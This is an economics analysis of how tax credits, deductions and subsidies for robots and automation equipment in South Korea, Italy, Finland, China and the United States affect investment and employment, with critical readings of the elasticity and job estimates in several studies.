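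President Moon Jae-in's government, which took office in May 2017, wanted to narrow the gap between large and small firms. It reduced several tax breaks for large companies at once, whatever their level of automation, and worries about robots do not seem to have prompted the cut in the automation credit. The reform is useful to researchers because firms' robot purchases did not cause it, but the credit cut's effect is harder to isolate because larger firms faced several other changes at the same time.

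### The fall in robot installations

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) studied the cut's effects on investment in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. The paper is also the first chapter of Braun's dissertation, which gives the full results. They used the International Federation of Robotics' counts of new robots by industry and year from 2014 to 2021. These counts do not identify the buyers, so the researchers compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan. They also compared Korean industries that had many affected firms with those that had few.

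After the reform, Korean industries installed 30.2 percent fewer robots a year than their Japanese counterparts, with a margin of error from about 3 to 50 percent. The paper's introduction gives 28 percent, which ITIF repeats. The gap in the number of robots, 547 fewer per industry per year, is not statistically significant.

As printed, the equation behind the 30 percent estimate includes a separate constant for each industry in each year but none for Korea, so it makes no use of the years before 2018. It measures how far Korean installations were below Japanese ones after the reform, not how much the gap had changed, so it counts any gap that already existed in 2017 as an effect of the reform. The error is probably modest, because Korean installations had caught up with Japan's around 2010.

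The comparison within Korea gives a much larger fall. Holtmann and colleagues ranked industries by the share of their firms that lost part of the credit. In the top two fifths, robot installations fell by 76 percent relative to the bottom two fifths. An estimate that allows for the many industries that buy no robots in a given year gives a fall of about 54 percent. The researchers also found that each extra percentage point of affected firms cut installations by about 7 percent. If that held across the whole range, an industry where every firm lost part of the credit would have installed 99.9 percent fewer robots than an industry where none did. That is implausible, so the industries with many large firms must have differed in some other way as well.

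### An elasticity of 14

A 30 percent fall after a 2.6 percent price rise gives an elasticity of nearly 12 by simple division. But percentages are misleading for changes this large, since a fall of 30 percent takes a rise of 43 percent to undo. Logarithms treat rises and falls alike:

price elasticity = ln(0.698) / ln(1.026) ≈ −0.36 / 0.026 ≈ −14

An elasticity of 14 is about twice Zwick and Mahon's figure for the average American firm and almost five times the rough figure for Japanese robot purchases. Its margin of error runs from about 1 to 27. The comparison within Korea implies an elasticity of more than 50, even if every firm in the top group of industries lost part of its credit and no firm in the bottom group did.

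Firms switching to similar equipment unaffected by the tax change is a weak explanation for the high elasticity, because the credit covered most types of automation equipment. Low use of the credit makes the elasticity harder to explain. Fewer than a quarter of large firms claimed it, and if the rest bought robots without it, the reform did not change their costs, so the claimants must have responded even more strongly than the average. Claimants probably bought a large share of the robots, which would reduce this problem, but the published results do not include that share.

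An ordinary response to a 2.6 percent price rise would explain only part of the estimated fall in installations. With an elasticity of 3, as in Japan, installations would fall by about 7 percent, and with Zwick and Mahon's 7.2, by about 17 percent. That leaves between 13 and 23 percentage points of the fall for other causes, although both figures are within the margin of error of the Korean estimate.

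### Other causes of the fall

Korean robot installations began to fall in 2017, while the old credit still applied, even though firms knew that the credit would shrink in January 2018 and had a reason to buy early. Early buying would have raised installations in 2017 and lowered them in 2018, so part of the fall after the reform would have reflected purchases moved forward rather than given up. Braun suggests that firms may have responded to the general direction of the new government's policy as well as to the credit itself. That could explain some early caution, but not why a firm that still wanted robots would wait for them to become more expensive. The early drop therefore suggests a cause that predates the tax change.

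Electronics is the most likely source of such a cause. Along with carmaking, it uses more robots than any other Korean industry. The few companies that make its main products, memory chips and display panels, tend to build new plants within a short period and then buy little for some time. They expanded heavily in 2016 and 2017, and memory prices fell sharply from late 2018. A single industry can dominate the robot counts. In the data that Holtmann and colleagues used, one industry installed almost 17,000 robots in a year, while half of the firms in their sample belonged to industries that installed 75 or fewer. Comparing the same industries in Japan removes shocks that hit electronics worldwide, but not those specific to the products that Korean companies make. The simplest way to find out how much electronics matters would be to leave it out, but none of the checks on the industry results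 does this.

In the same year, the government also raised the corporate tax rate on profits above 300 billion won from 22 to 25 percent and reduced large firms' tax credits for research and safety equipment. The rate rise probably accounts for only a small part of the fall. Kwon's *Korean Corporate Tax Share 1.3 Times OECD Average* reports a Korean estimate that a 3-point cut in the corporate tax rate raises total investment by 3.5 percent. By that estimate, the 2018 rise would lower investment by about as much, and only among the most profitable firms.

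South Korea's minimum wage rose by 16.4 percent in 2018. Higher wages make robots more attractive, so the increase should have raised robot installations and offset part of the effect of the smaller credit. It could have lowered installations only if higher wage costs led firms to produce less, but robots are most common in electronics and car plants, where few workers earn the minimum wage.

The tax changes in Japan are the biggest problem for the elasticity. Japan's tax break for advanced equipment, described in the previous section, ended for large firms in March 2017. The after-tax price of a robot for a large Japanese firm was therefore nearly 5 percent higher from 2018 on than its average in the previous four years. For a large Korean firm, it rose by 2.6 percent. Robots thus became about 2 percent cheaper for large Korean firms relative to large Japanese ones, yet Korean installations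 fell by 30 percent relative to Japanese installations. If tax breaks had been the main influence in both countries, Korean installations should have risen relative to Japanese ones.

Most large firms in both Japan and Korea never claimed the tax break. The more likely explanation is that demand for robots grew faster in Japan for other reasons, or that Korea's electronics companies had finished a round of building. The smaller credit may well have reduced robot purchases, as tax changes in other countries suggest. But the elasticity of 14 mostly reflects other differences between the two countries, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a robot tax elsewhere.

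### Firms short of cash

Comparing firms within Korea avoids the problem with Japan. Holtmann and colleagues used company accounts for about 2,500 Korean firms from 2014 to 2021. They matched each firm that lost part of its credit with firms that kept the full credit and were similar in industry, legal form, age, assets, staff costs and past investment. Because matched firms are similar in size, the difference in their credits often depends on whether they belong to a business group. The researchers left out firms with operating profits above 300 billion won, whose corporate tax rate had risen. This keeps the tax increase from affecting the comparison, but it excludes the largest companies, which buy many of the country's robots.

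The study measured each firm's total investment in fixed assets, including software and other intangibles. Affected firms cut this investment by 2.8 percentage points of their total assets relative to the others, which is nearly half the sample average of about 6 percent a year. That would imply an elasticity above 20, even though much of a firm's investment, such as buildings and vehicles, never qualified for the credit. The fall was largest in 2018, shrank over the next two years and grew again in 2021.

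The whole fall came from firms that the study classes as financially constrained. It used an index based on a firm's size and age, because small, young firms usually find it hardest to borrow:

index = −0.737 × size + 0.043 × size² − 0.040 × age

Size is the logarithm of assets in millions of dollars. A higher index means tighter constraints. A ten-year-old firm with assets of $10 million scores −1.9, and a thirty-year-old firm with $100 million scores −3.7. The researchers split the sample at the median, about −2.65.

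| | Easy access to finance | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, in points of assets | no change | −5.5 |
| Employees | +4% | no clear change |
| Sales | +6% | no clear change |
| Operating profit | +19% | no clear change |

Splitting the firms by how much cash they held gave similar results. This is consistent with American and Japanese evidence that tax breaks most affect firms short of cash. A robot tax would probably burden firms that depend on their own cash the most, while firms that can borrow would adjust in other ways.

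The size of the Korean response is much harder to believe than its direction. A two-point cut in the credit costs a firm 2 percent of what it spends on qualifying equipment. A firm that invests 6 percent of its assets, all in such equipment, loses cash worth 0.12 percent of its assets a year. Even a fast-growing firm that invests 15 percent loses only 0.3 percent. That loss seems too small to make a firm cut its investment by 5.5 percent of assets, even if it has great difficulty borrowing. The comparison may instead reflect the new government's other measures to support small independent firms. If these encouraged the comparison firms to invest more, affected firms would appear to have cut back.

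The gains at firms with easy access to finance raise a similar doubt. Holtmann and colleagues conclude that the old credit had led these firms to buy too many robots, and that the firms used their money better after the cut. But a two-point credit can make an otherwise unprofitable purchase worthwhile only if the machine is worth at most about 2.6 percent less than it costs. A firm that invests 6 percent of its assets would therefore gain no more than 0.16 percent of its assets by cancelling all such purchases. The estimated rise in gross profit is nearly 6 percent, or about 1 percent of assets every year for the average firm in the sample. These firms were probably growing faster for reasons unrelated to the credit.

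The study tried to link the gains to investment more directly by using the reform as an instrument. This cannot work for firms with easy access to finance, because the reform did not measurably change their total investment. The F-statistic for these firms is 0.19, while a common rule of thumb requires at least 10 before trusting such an estimate. One result implies that investing an extra 1 percent of assets would eliminate more than 99 percent of a firm's profit.

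### Employment and pay

The paper's summary says that affected firms hired more workers, but the full results are weaker. Across all affected firms, employment rose by 2 percent relative to unaffected firms, which is not statistically significant. Firms with easy access to finance increased their staff by about 4 percent, but their total staff costs barely changed, so Holtmann and colleagues infer that the new employees were mostly low-paid. At firms with limited access to finance, the estimated rise was 1.9 percent, also not significant. The difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error, so the data do not show that only firms with easy access to finance replaced robots with people.

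For the other estimate, Kang, Lee and Quach mainly compared firms on either side of the sales limits that determine the credit's rate. They also found that affected firms adopted fewer robots and shifted somewhat toward labor. Among firms with yearly sales of 50 to 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell.

This amounts to about 1.5 percent more jobs for each 1 percent rise in the price of automation equipment. American studies of bonus depreciation suggest the opposite, but that tax break covers all kinds of equipment, while the Korean credit mainly covered automation equipment.

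Still, a rise in employment of about 4 percent is surprisingly large. The average firm in Holtmann and colleagues' sample had 175 employees and invested about 4.2 billion won a year. Even if all of that investment had qualified for the credit, the reform would have cost the firm only 84 million won a year, or about $65,000. A 4 percent rise means the firm would have hired seven people in response.

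The rise in employment also looks large next to estimates of robots' effect on jobs in Korea. A Bank of Korea study, described in Asia Economy's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, found that firms that adopted robots cut employment by about 2 percent compared with firms that did not. If adopting robots reduces a firm's employment by 2 percent, then deterring some firms from buying them cannot raise average employment by 4 percent. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found instead that robots raised employment at Korean firms, at first through temporary jobs. If so, a smaller credit should have reduced hiring.

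Two labor laws may explain some of the employment gain. The higher minimum wage in 2018 raised pay most at small independent firms, which kept the full credit and served as the comparison group. If these firms responded by hiring less, affected firms would seem to have hired more. Pay per worker at affected firms would also seem to have fallen, because it had risen at the comparison firms. In July 2018 the government also began to lower the maximum working week from 68 to 52 hours, starting with employers of 300 or more. Firms that lost overtime hours had to hire more people and paid each of them less. Both laws would produce the higher employment and lower earnings per worker that Kang, Lee and Quach found, without any change in robot purchases. Holtmann and colleagues matched firms by size, which should limit the effect of the working-hours law on their results. Matching by size would not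 limit the effect of the minimum wage if group members paid better than independent firms.

The evidence on jobs is weaker than the evidence on robots, because the job gains reported in the two studies are too large for the tax change to explain and coincide with reforms that affect hiring directly. Still, neither study gives reason to expect that making automation slightly more expensive would cause a large loss of jobs.

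### The credit since the reform

At the start of 2021, the government merged the automation credit with others into an integrated investment tax credit, which covers most business equipment. The last year in Holtmann and colleagues' data therefore falls under different rules, so the wider gap in investment that year may not be an effect of the 2018 cut.

Since then the government has used the credit to favor particular industries. The law sets special rates for investment in "national strategic technologies", and in 2024 the government proposed extending these rates from the end of that year to the end of 2027 (KPMG 2024). The 2025 tax plan widened the benefits for AI, with higher rates than for ordinary equipment (Asia Economy, *Expanded AI Tax Benefits*), even as politicians discussed taxing the use of AI. ITIF's president has called for a general credit of 10 percent for firms of every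 size and 25 percent for strategic technologies.

In March 2026, draft rules from the finance ministry added factories for environmentally friendly ships and for a type of electrical steel to the investments that qualify for the strategic and growth-technology rates. In August the government proposed a further credit for domestic production, according to BKL's *2026 Proposed Tax Amendments Related to International Taxation* (2026).

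The government also gives firms a tax credit for hiring. A firm that adds full-time employees can claim between 4 million and 15.5 million won for each one, depending on its size and location, for up to three years. It must repay the credit if it cuts staff within two to three years. The 2025 reform extended the credit to the end of 2028, according to KPMG. A Korean firm that installs robots and hires people to run them can therefore claim tax credits for both.

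## Subsidies aimed at robots and digital equipment in Italy, Finland and China

Since 2017 Italy has offered tax breaks worth up to half the cost of a machine, but only if the firm connects it to its computer network. South Korea's automation credit, by comparison, never exceeded 7 percent of a machine's cost. Finland has given small manufacturers cash grants for new machinery, and Chinese cities have paid firms to buy robots. Such programs can reduce a firm's cost of buying a machine by much more than a faster write-off does, and they let a government favor one kind of technology over another.

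### Italy's 250 percent deduction

Italy's budget law for 2017 introduced "hyper-depreciation", which let a firm deduct 250 percent of the cost of a qualifying machine over its normal write-off period. At a corporate tax rate of 24 percent, the extra 150 percent saved €36,000 in tax for every €100,000 spent. Spread over a ten-year write-off, that saving had a present value of about €27,000 at a 7 percent discount rate.

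A qualifying machine had to be on an official list and exchange data with the firm's IT systems, for example by receiving production instructions from them. Firms could deduct less for other new machinery, 140 percent of its cost. In 2020 the government replaced hyper-depreciation with a tax credit, part of the Transition 4.0 program, and then changed the credit's rate several times. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, the 2026 budget brought hyper-depreciation back with an extra deduction of up to 180 percent.

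The table shows the highest rate in each period. Larger purchases have received lower rates since 2019. The prices are for a firm that takes ten equal yearly deductions and can use the whole subsidy.

| Period | Highest rate | After-tax price | Price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | none | 1.08 | none |
| 2017 to 2018 | 250% deduction | 0.72 | 33% |
| 2019 | 270% deduction | 0.68 | 37% |
| 2020 | 40% credit over five years | 0.62 | 43% |
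| 2021 | 50% credit over three years | 0.46 | 57% |
| 2022 | 40% credit over three years | 0.59 | 46% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 20% credit over three years | 0.83 | 23% |
| 2026 | 280% deduction | 0.65 | 40% |

Even the smallest of these cuts is several times larger than the 3 percent that full expensing takes off the price of five-year equipment in the United States.

### Who claimed hyper-depreciation, and whom they hired

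*The Impact of Digitalization Policies* (Bratta, Romano and colleagues, 2020) links Italian tax returns to company accounts and official hiring records. The researchers came from the finance ministry and Confindustria, Italy's main employers' federation, which had an interest in the subsidy scheme's success. *Crescono gli occupati grazie agli investimenti agevolati in tecnologie 4.0* (Romano, 2020) gives the details for the scheme's first year.

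About 8,000 companies claimed for €3.8 billion of machinery in 2017. Many machines ordered that year arrived too late to be included, so the researchers estimate the total at about €7 billion, or 8.5 percent of a normal year's private spending on machinery. The government had expected €10 billion. Manufacturers accounted for 83 percent of the spending. Companies with more than 250 employees were 4 percent of claimants but bought a third of the equipment, spending €4.2 million each on average.

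Romano reports that almost 85 percent of claimants had never invested in such technology before, and infers that much of the spending would not have happened without the tax break. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey behind it counts a firm as an earlier adopter only if it invested in at least two of six technologies, such as smart robots and cloud computing, between 2014 and 2016. By that definition, about 91 percent of all the firms surveyed were not earlier adopters, so claimants were somewhat more likely than the average firm to have adopted earlier.

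To estimate the effect on jobs, the researchers matched each claimant with a similar company that had not claimed in 2017. By March 2019 employment had grown by 11.3 percent at the claimants and 4.4 percent at the matched companies. Almost all of this gap of about 7 points came from extra hiring, since both groups lost or dismissed workers at about the same rate. The next table shows how much faster monthly hiring grew at claimants than at the matched companies, in percentage points relative to 2016.

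| Group | Extra growth in hiring |
|---|---|
| Workers under 35 | 2.6 |
| Workers over 35 | 1.3 |
| Skilled manual workers and machine operators | 2.2 |
| Highly skilled occupations | 0.5 |
| Unskilled occupations | 0.5 |
| Smallest firms, all workers | 1.6 |
| Large firms, all workers | 10.9 |

Large firms also hired about 8 points more highly skilled workers than the firms they were matched with. Machine operators gained more than most other groups, as production workers did in the American factories that Curtis and colleagues studied.

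These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the tax break from the effect of the plans that led firms to use it, because the companies were matched on past accounts, which do not show who had full order books. This could make the gap too large. But some of the matched companies probably claimed the tax break in 2018, which would make the gap too small. The 7 points are best read as the difference between firms that invested early and firms that did not.

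### What the Italian tax credit achieved

*Transition 4.0 Plan* (2026), by the Bank of Italy and the Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance, evaluates the tax credit that followed. Between 2020 and 2023, firms claimed almost €22 billion in credits on €60 billion of networked machinery. About 30 percent of large firms claimed the credit, compared with 2 percent of the smallest.

The credit had the strongest effect on the smallest firms, raising their yearly investment rate by 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The increase was 1.5 points at small firms, 0.7 at medium-sized firms and 0.4 at large ones, compared with an earlier rate of around 5 percent. Each euro of credit produced €1.50 to €2 of additional investment. At the lower figure, the credit added about €33 billion. If all of that went on qualifying machines, firms would have bought €27 billion of the €60 billion without the credit.

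The credits averaged 36 percent of the cost and cut the after-tax price by about 41 percent. The same logarithmic formula as for South Korea gives

price elasticity = ln(60/27) / −ln(1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.80 / 0.53 ≈ 1.5

Extra investment of €2 per euro of credit implies an elasticity of about 2.5. Both figures are probably too high, because a firm can claim the credit only when it buys machinery. Comparing claimants with other firms would therefore show more investment among claimants even if the credit had no effect, unless the other firms had similar investment plans.

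The 2023 cut in the credit gives a rough second estimate of the elasticity. The top rate fell from 40 to 20 percent, and purchases of qualifying machinery fell from €23.2 billion to €11.3 billion. The average price rose by about 37 percent, which implies an elasticity of 2.3. However, the 2023 data are provisional, and firms that knew the rate would fall had a strong reason to buy in 2022.

Employment responded much less than investment. It rose by 3 to 5 percentage points at the smallest firms and by 2 to 3 points at small ones, with no detectable effect at large firms. Overall, the credit raised employment at the firms that claimed it by 0.7 to 3.4 percent. That is less than 0.1 percent for each 1 percent cut in the price of qualifying machines, compared with the 2.5 percent implied by the American county study. The two figures are not fully comparable, because bonus depreciation covered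 nearly all equipment, but that difference in coverage cannot explain so wide a gap. If employment had responded as strongly in Italy, firms that bought half their equipment at a 41 percent discount would have increased their staff by about half.

Each additional job from Italy's credit cost the government €109,000 to €270,000, compared with estimates of $20,000 to $50,000 per job for bonus depreciation. Income tax from the new jobs recovered only 4 to 8 percent of the credit's cost. Capital per worker rose sharply at small firms, but productivity rose only slightly at the smallest firms and not at all at larger ones.

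The evaluation found no systematic change in the mix of workers. Large firms had increased their hiring most under hyper-depreciation, but the credit did not raise their employment. One reason may be that the credit was capped at €20 million of spending, while hyper-depreciation had no limit in its first two years. Or the large firms that claimed early may simply have been growing faster.

Generous deductions can also affect how firms report their profits. Bonacchi and Menicacci (2025), in *Unintended consequences of tax incentives on the accounting quality of private firms*, link tax incentives to earnings management (adjusting the accounts to show higher or lower profit) and find that the effect depends on who owns the firm.

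### Winning and losing applicants in Finland

Finland's grants allow a better comparison because the rejected applicants had also planned to buy machinery. Regional offices called ELY Centers award the grants, which the European Union and the Finnish state fund jointly. A typical grant is €80,000 and reimburses 15 to 35 percent of the cost of new production equipment, such as robots, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools. Firms that receive a grant may choose any new machine.

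Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, compared about 2,000 successful and rejected grant applicants between 1994 and 2018. The grant offices reject about 15 percent of applications, for reasons such as an exhausted budget, a missed deadline or a plan to buy a second-hand machine. Rejections for weak finances, or because an office judged that the grant would make no difference, are more of a problem for the comparison.

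To deal with this, the researchers converted the report that an official writes on each application into numbers representing its meaning, then trained a statistical model on them to predict whether the firm would win the subsidy. Comparing winners and losers with the same predicted chance removes differences that the official noticed and wrote down. For example, one firm planned to buy a flatbed laser and another an engraving machine. Officials praised both projects, and both firms had a predicted chance of 94 percent, but only the first won.

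Winners and losers had followed similar trends in investment, employment and education before they applied. Over the next five years, the winners' employment rose by 23 percent and their revenue by about 30 percent relative to the losers. The share of production workers, average years of education, wages and productivity did not detectably change. The data rule out a rise in average education of more than 0.15 years.

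The average firm had 17 employees, so a 23 percent rise is about four jobs. When the researchers related employment to the size of each grant instead, they found 0.25 jobs for every €10,000, or two jobs for a typical grant. The percentage estimate is probably larger because it counts a firm of five people as heavily as a firm of fifty. At the lower estimate, each job cost €40,000 in grants.

Machinery investment rose by €103,800 from a base of €108,000. The grant cut the price of one large project by 15 to 35 percent, so an €80,000 grant implies a project costing between €230,000 and €530,000, most of which the firm would have carried out anyway. On that basis, the elasticity is about 1.3 to 1.4. Dividing the near-doubling of investment by the price cut would give a misleading elasticity of roughly 3 to 6, because the base is the firm's usual spending, not the cost of the project.

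Relating investment to the size of the grant gives an even lower figure, €1 of extra machinery per euro of grant. This corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, whatever share of the cost the grant covers. Suppose a firm that would have spent €100,000 on machinery buys €125,000 worth because a grant covers 20 percent of the cost. The grant pays €25,000, and the firm pays the same €100,000 it would have spent without the grant.

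### New products and the limits of automation

Researchers also read the Finnish applications and recorded every reason firms gave for wanting the machines. About 74 percent of firms mentioned expansion, 31 percent new products and 30 percent better quality. Only 14 percent mentioned saving or changing labor, and fewer than 5 percent mentioned labor without also planning to change what they made.

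One firm that made pistons for industrial engines bought a robotic arm and a computer-controlled machine tool. The arm automated some tasks, but the chief executive wanted the equipment because the old machines could not make the new pistons. The firm's sales and employment both grew. In the wider sample, firms that won subsidies became 4 percentage points more likely to export, from a base of 28 percent, and both introduced and dropped products more often. Their prices rose by about 30 percent, though the price data are noisy and cover only some firms. A firm that had automated to cut costs would more likely have lowered its prices.

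An earlier version, *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), made a stronger claim. It reported that 91 percent of firms cited new products, changing demand or similar reasons, and concluded that firms had used technology to make new kinds of output and not to replace workers. The 2025 version describes the main effect as expansion, of which new products are one form. Both versions find that the grants did not lead firms to replace workers.

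Applicants may have emphasized growth because the program also aims to create jobs. But firms gave similar answers in confidential surveys unrelated to the grants, where 43 percent rated customer-specific solutions as highly important and 21 percent gave that rating to lower labor costs. The researchers also found similar effects for large machinery purchases that no grant had triggered.

The main limit on the result is the kind of firm studied. These manufacturers make specialized parts in small batches, and their managers explained that automating a task pays off only over long production runs of the same item. Car and electronics plants, where most industrial robots are used, have such runs. The Finnish firms that aimed mainly to save labor hired less and showed some shift toward educated workers, but there were too few of them to draw a strong conclusion.

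Only 5 percent of applications mentioned software or IT. Finnish manufacturing industries that spent more on IT increased their share of educated workers, while those that spent more on machinery did not. Gaggl and Wright, and Tuzel and Zhang, also found that computers changed the mix of jobs in offices and shops. The Finnish IT result is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the type of machine affects workers more than the type of subsidy does.

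### Tax breaks for equipment in China

China has cut the cost of equipment through the tax system as well as direct subsidies. In 2004 the government began to let firms in certain provinces and industries reclaim value-added tax on machinery, and it finished extending the policy in 2009. At the usual 17 percent rate, this cut the price of a machine by about 14.5 percent.

Studies disagree about whether the reform raised investment. Liu and Mao (2019), in *How Do Tax Incentives Affect Investment and Productivity*, found that it raised investment by 38.4 percent and productivity by 8.9 percent relative to unaffected firms, with larger gains at financially constrained firms. The investment response implies an elasticity of about 2. Cai and Harrison (2018), in *Industrial Policy in China*, found no rise in the investment rate after the 2004 change. Firms shifted spending from other assets to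 machinery, and employment fell significantly.

The difference may come from timing, since Liu and Mao's data begin in 2005 and include the years after the scheme became nationwide. Cai and Harrison's result is the clearest case of a tax break for machines reducing jobs. Because firms did not invest more in total, they probably added few jobs through expansion to offset those replaced by machines.

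China's 2014 reform let firms in six selected sectors shorten the write-off period for new equipment by up to 40 percent, according to the law firm CMS (2014). For a machine normally written off over ten years, the full reduction was worth about 3 percent of the price at the country's 25 percent tax rate.

Fan and Liu (2020), in *Tax Compliance and Investment Incentives*, found that the policy raised investment, especially in machinery. But the response was strongest at large, cash-rich firms, the opposite of the pattern in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Fan and Liu attribute this to tax compliance. A firm that hides much of its profit pays little tax, so it gains little from an extra deduction, and in China small, cash-poor firms are more likely to hide profit. The effect was larger in counties that enforced taxes strictly and smaller in provinces with more tax fraud. Tax returns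 from one large province show only a limited response overall, so the national average is uncertain.

### Robot subsidies in Chinese cities

Direct subsidies do not depend on a firm's taxable profit. At least 21 Chinese cities and five provinces subsidize industrial robots, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Leap into Robotics for Industry*. In the southern manufacturing province of Guangdong, more than 2,000 firms accepted public money to replace human work with machines.

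Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion*, compared Chinese cities that introduced a robot subsidy at different times. After a city introduced the subsidy, applications for robot patents rose by 13 percent, the number of new manufacturing firms fell by 14 percent, and the turnover of larger industrial companies rose. Fewer new firms probably entered because robots suit companies with enough output to use them fully, so the subsidy helped those companies grow and made it harder for new firms to compete. Patents measure invention, not purchases, so these results do not give a price elasticity of demand for robots.

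They also do not show what happened to jobs. *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs* (2019) found that employment and wages fell substantially in cities more exposed to robots between 2000 and 2016. That estimate covers robots that firms bought for any reason, including rising wages, so it does not isolate the effect of the subsidies. However, the finding makes it less likely that Chinese firms used their robots as the Finnish workshops did.

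Some recent subsidies go to robot makers instead of buyers. Shanghai offers up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) per project supporting its robotics industry, according to Yicai's *Financing, Subsidies Quietly Fuel Yangtze River Delta’s Robotics Boom*. Such subsidies can lower the price for every buyer, including foreign ones, while a city's purchase subsidy helps only local firms.

### What a targeted subsidy can steer

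A targeted subsidy can strongly influence which machine a firm buys. In Italy in 2017, the after-tax price was 0.98 for an ordinary new machine and 0.72 for a networked one. The networked machine would have been cheaper for a firm even if its list price was up to 36 percent higher and the firm had no use for the connection. A general write-off also changes what firms buy, but only by favoring the assets they would otherwise have written off most slowly.

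Such precise rules also leave gaps when technology changes. Italy's 2026 scheme excludes software that firms rent by subscription, which is how many businesses use AI. Confindustria argues that this deprives most firms of support for adopting AI, and wants the government to restore a 2019 rule that solved the problem under the earlier scheme. In Britain, an allowance for owned equipment similarly discouraged firms from using cloud computing.

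A list of eligible goods also gives firms a reason to describe other spending as eligible. China offered lower corporate tax rates to companies that spent enough on research, and VoxChina's *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* reports that a considerable part of the rise in research spending was relabeled costs, such as administrative salaries. Spending on machinery is harder to fake than spending on research, and governments can require proof. Finland pays grants only for verified costs and audits about 30 percent of recipients. Such checks confirm that the machine exists, but they don't show whether the firm would have bought it without the subsidy.

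A subsidy can steer what a firm buys without determining how the firm uses it. When Hirvonen and colleagues divided the Finnish projects into automated equipment, such as robots, and equipment that needs an operator, employment rose after both kinds of purchase and the skill mix stayed the same. A government that wants fewer jobs lost to automation would learn little from whether a machine counts as a robot. It would need to know whether the firm planned to make more or to make the same output with fewer people. Finland's officials could read this in the firm's application, but a tax authority cannot see it on a return.

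When a subsidy is larger, a smaller share of the money goes to purchases firms had already planned. That share was 90 percent or more in Britain, where price cuts were below 6 percent. It was between 55 and 80 percent for a typical Finnish project, and roughly 27 to 45 percent under Italy's credit if the official estimates are right. But the government also pays more on each purchase when the subsidy is larger, so the lower share does not make it better value. With an elasticity of 1, one euro of subsidy buys about one euro of extra machinery, whether the subsidy covers 5 percent of the cost or 50 percent.

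## Taxing labor more heavily than machines

In the United States, full expensing lowers the price of a computer by about 3 percent. Payroll taxes take 15.3 percent of most wages, in addition to income tax. For a firm choosing between a machine and a worker, the tax on the worker could therefore matter more than any tax break for the machine. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) measured the effective tax rates on workers and machines and concluded that American taxes lead firms to automate too much.

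### Measuring the two tax rates

The effective tax rate on labor is the share of a firm's spending on a worker that never reaches the worker. The researchers calculate it as

labor tax = [salary × (income tax rate + payroll tax rate) + 0.35 × benefits] / (salary + benefits)

The payroll tax rate of 15.3 percent includes the employer's and the employee's share. The income tax rate is about 10 percent, the average for the bottom 95 percent of earners. Benefits such as health insurance are tax-free, but earlier studies suggest that workers value a dollar of them at 65 cents, so the formula treats the other 35 cents as a tax. If a firm spends $90 on salary and $10 on benefits, taxes take about $22.80 and another $3.50 is lost on benefits. The total is $26.30, so the effective tax rate on labor is about 26 percent.

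The national average is about 25.5 percent. The rate rises to 33.5 percent if it includes the public support people lose when they take a job, which averages about $4,900 a year.

For a machine, the effective rate compares what the machine earns each year, after wear and tear, with what investors keep after tax. The researchers cannot observe a machine's earnings, so they assume that firms keep buying until the last machine only just pays for itself. For a company that raises money from shareholders, that machine must earn

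return before tax = P × (r + d) − d

where P is the after-tax price, r is the return that shareholders require and d is the share of its value that the machine loses each year. Equipment loses about 14.8 percent a year, and shareholders require about 4.4 percent. If the tax rate is 35 percent and the deductions are worth 90 cents per dollar, P is 1.054 and the machine must earn 5.4 percent. The company's taxes then take 19 percent of the return. With full expensing, P is 1 and they take nothing.

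Shareholders also pay tax on dividends and capital gains, though the average rate is only about 15 percent because funds and retirement accounts hold most shares. When a company borrows, it can also deduct the interest, so the effective rate on a machine it expenses can fall below zero. The researchers averaged the rates across types of business and sources of finance.

| | 2000 | 2010s, before the 2017 act | After the 2017 act |
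|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Equipment and software | about 20% | about 10% | about 5% |

More generous depreciation rules, mainly bonus depreciation, account for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

The difference in cost is smaller than the gap between the two tax rates suggests. The tax on labor applies to everything the firm spends on a worker, while the tax on equipment applies only to the return after wear and tear, which is less than a quarter of the yearly cost of using the equipment. If investors require a 4 percent return after tax, the fall in the effective rate on equipment from 20 to 5 percent made it only about 4 percent cheaper to use. Raising the rate from 5 percent to labor's 25.5 percent would make equipment about 6 percent more expensive to use.

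### Why barely profitable automation matters most

In the researchers' model, producing goods requires many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. For some tasks the two cost about the same, so automating those tasks saves a firm almost nothing.

Suppose a task costs $100 to do with a worker and $99 with a machine. The firm saves $1 by buying the machine. But $25.50 of the $100 was tax, so the worker took home $74.50. The model also assumes that workers' time is worth 15 percent less to them than their take-home pay, for reasons such as bargaining that raises wages. The researchers base this figure on how much people's earnings fall after they lose a job. The worker's time is then worth about $63. The machine's $99 includes only about $2 in tax, so the country uses $97 of resources to free $63 worth of time. If the worker stays out of work, the country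 loses $34 so that the firm can save $1. If the worker quickly finds an equally good job, almost all of that loss disappears.

The country gains if the machine costs $50, because the machine then uses resources worth less than the worker's time. A tax that stops firms from buying the $99 machine raises their production costs by only $1, while one that stops them from buying the $50 machine wastes a useful technology. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose an "automation tax" only on machines used in tasks that people still do nearly as well. They distinguish it from a tax on all robots or all equipment, which would also reduce the use of machines in tasks that are clearly better automated. Automating those tasks makes their output cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people do.

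The automation tax is a second-best policy. If the government could set the ordinary taxes on labor and capital freely, prices would reflect what workers and machines really cost the country, and firms would make the right choices themselves. The best tax rates, T, satisfy

T(capital) / (1 − T(capital)) = m / e(capital)

T(labor) / (1 − T(labor)) = m / e(labor) − 0.15 × (1 − m)

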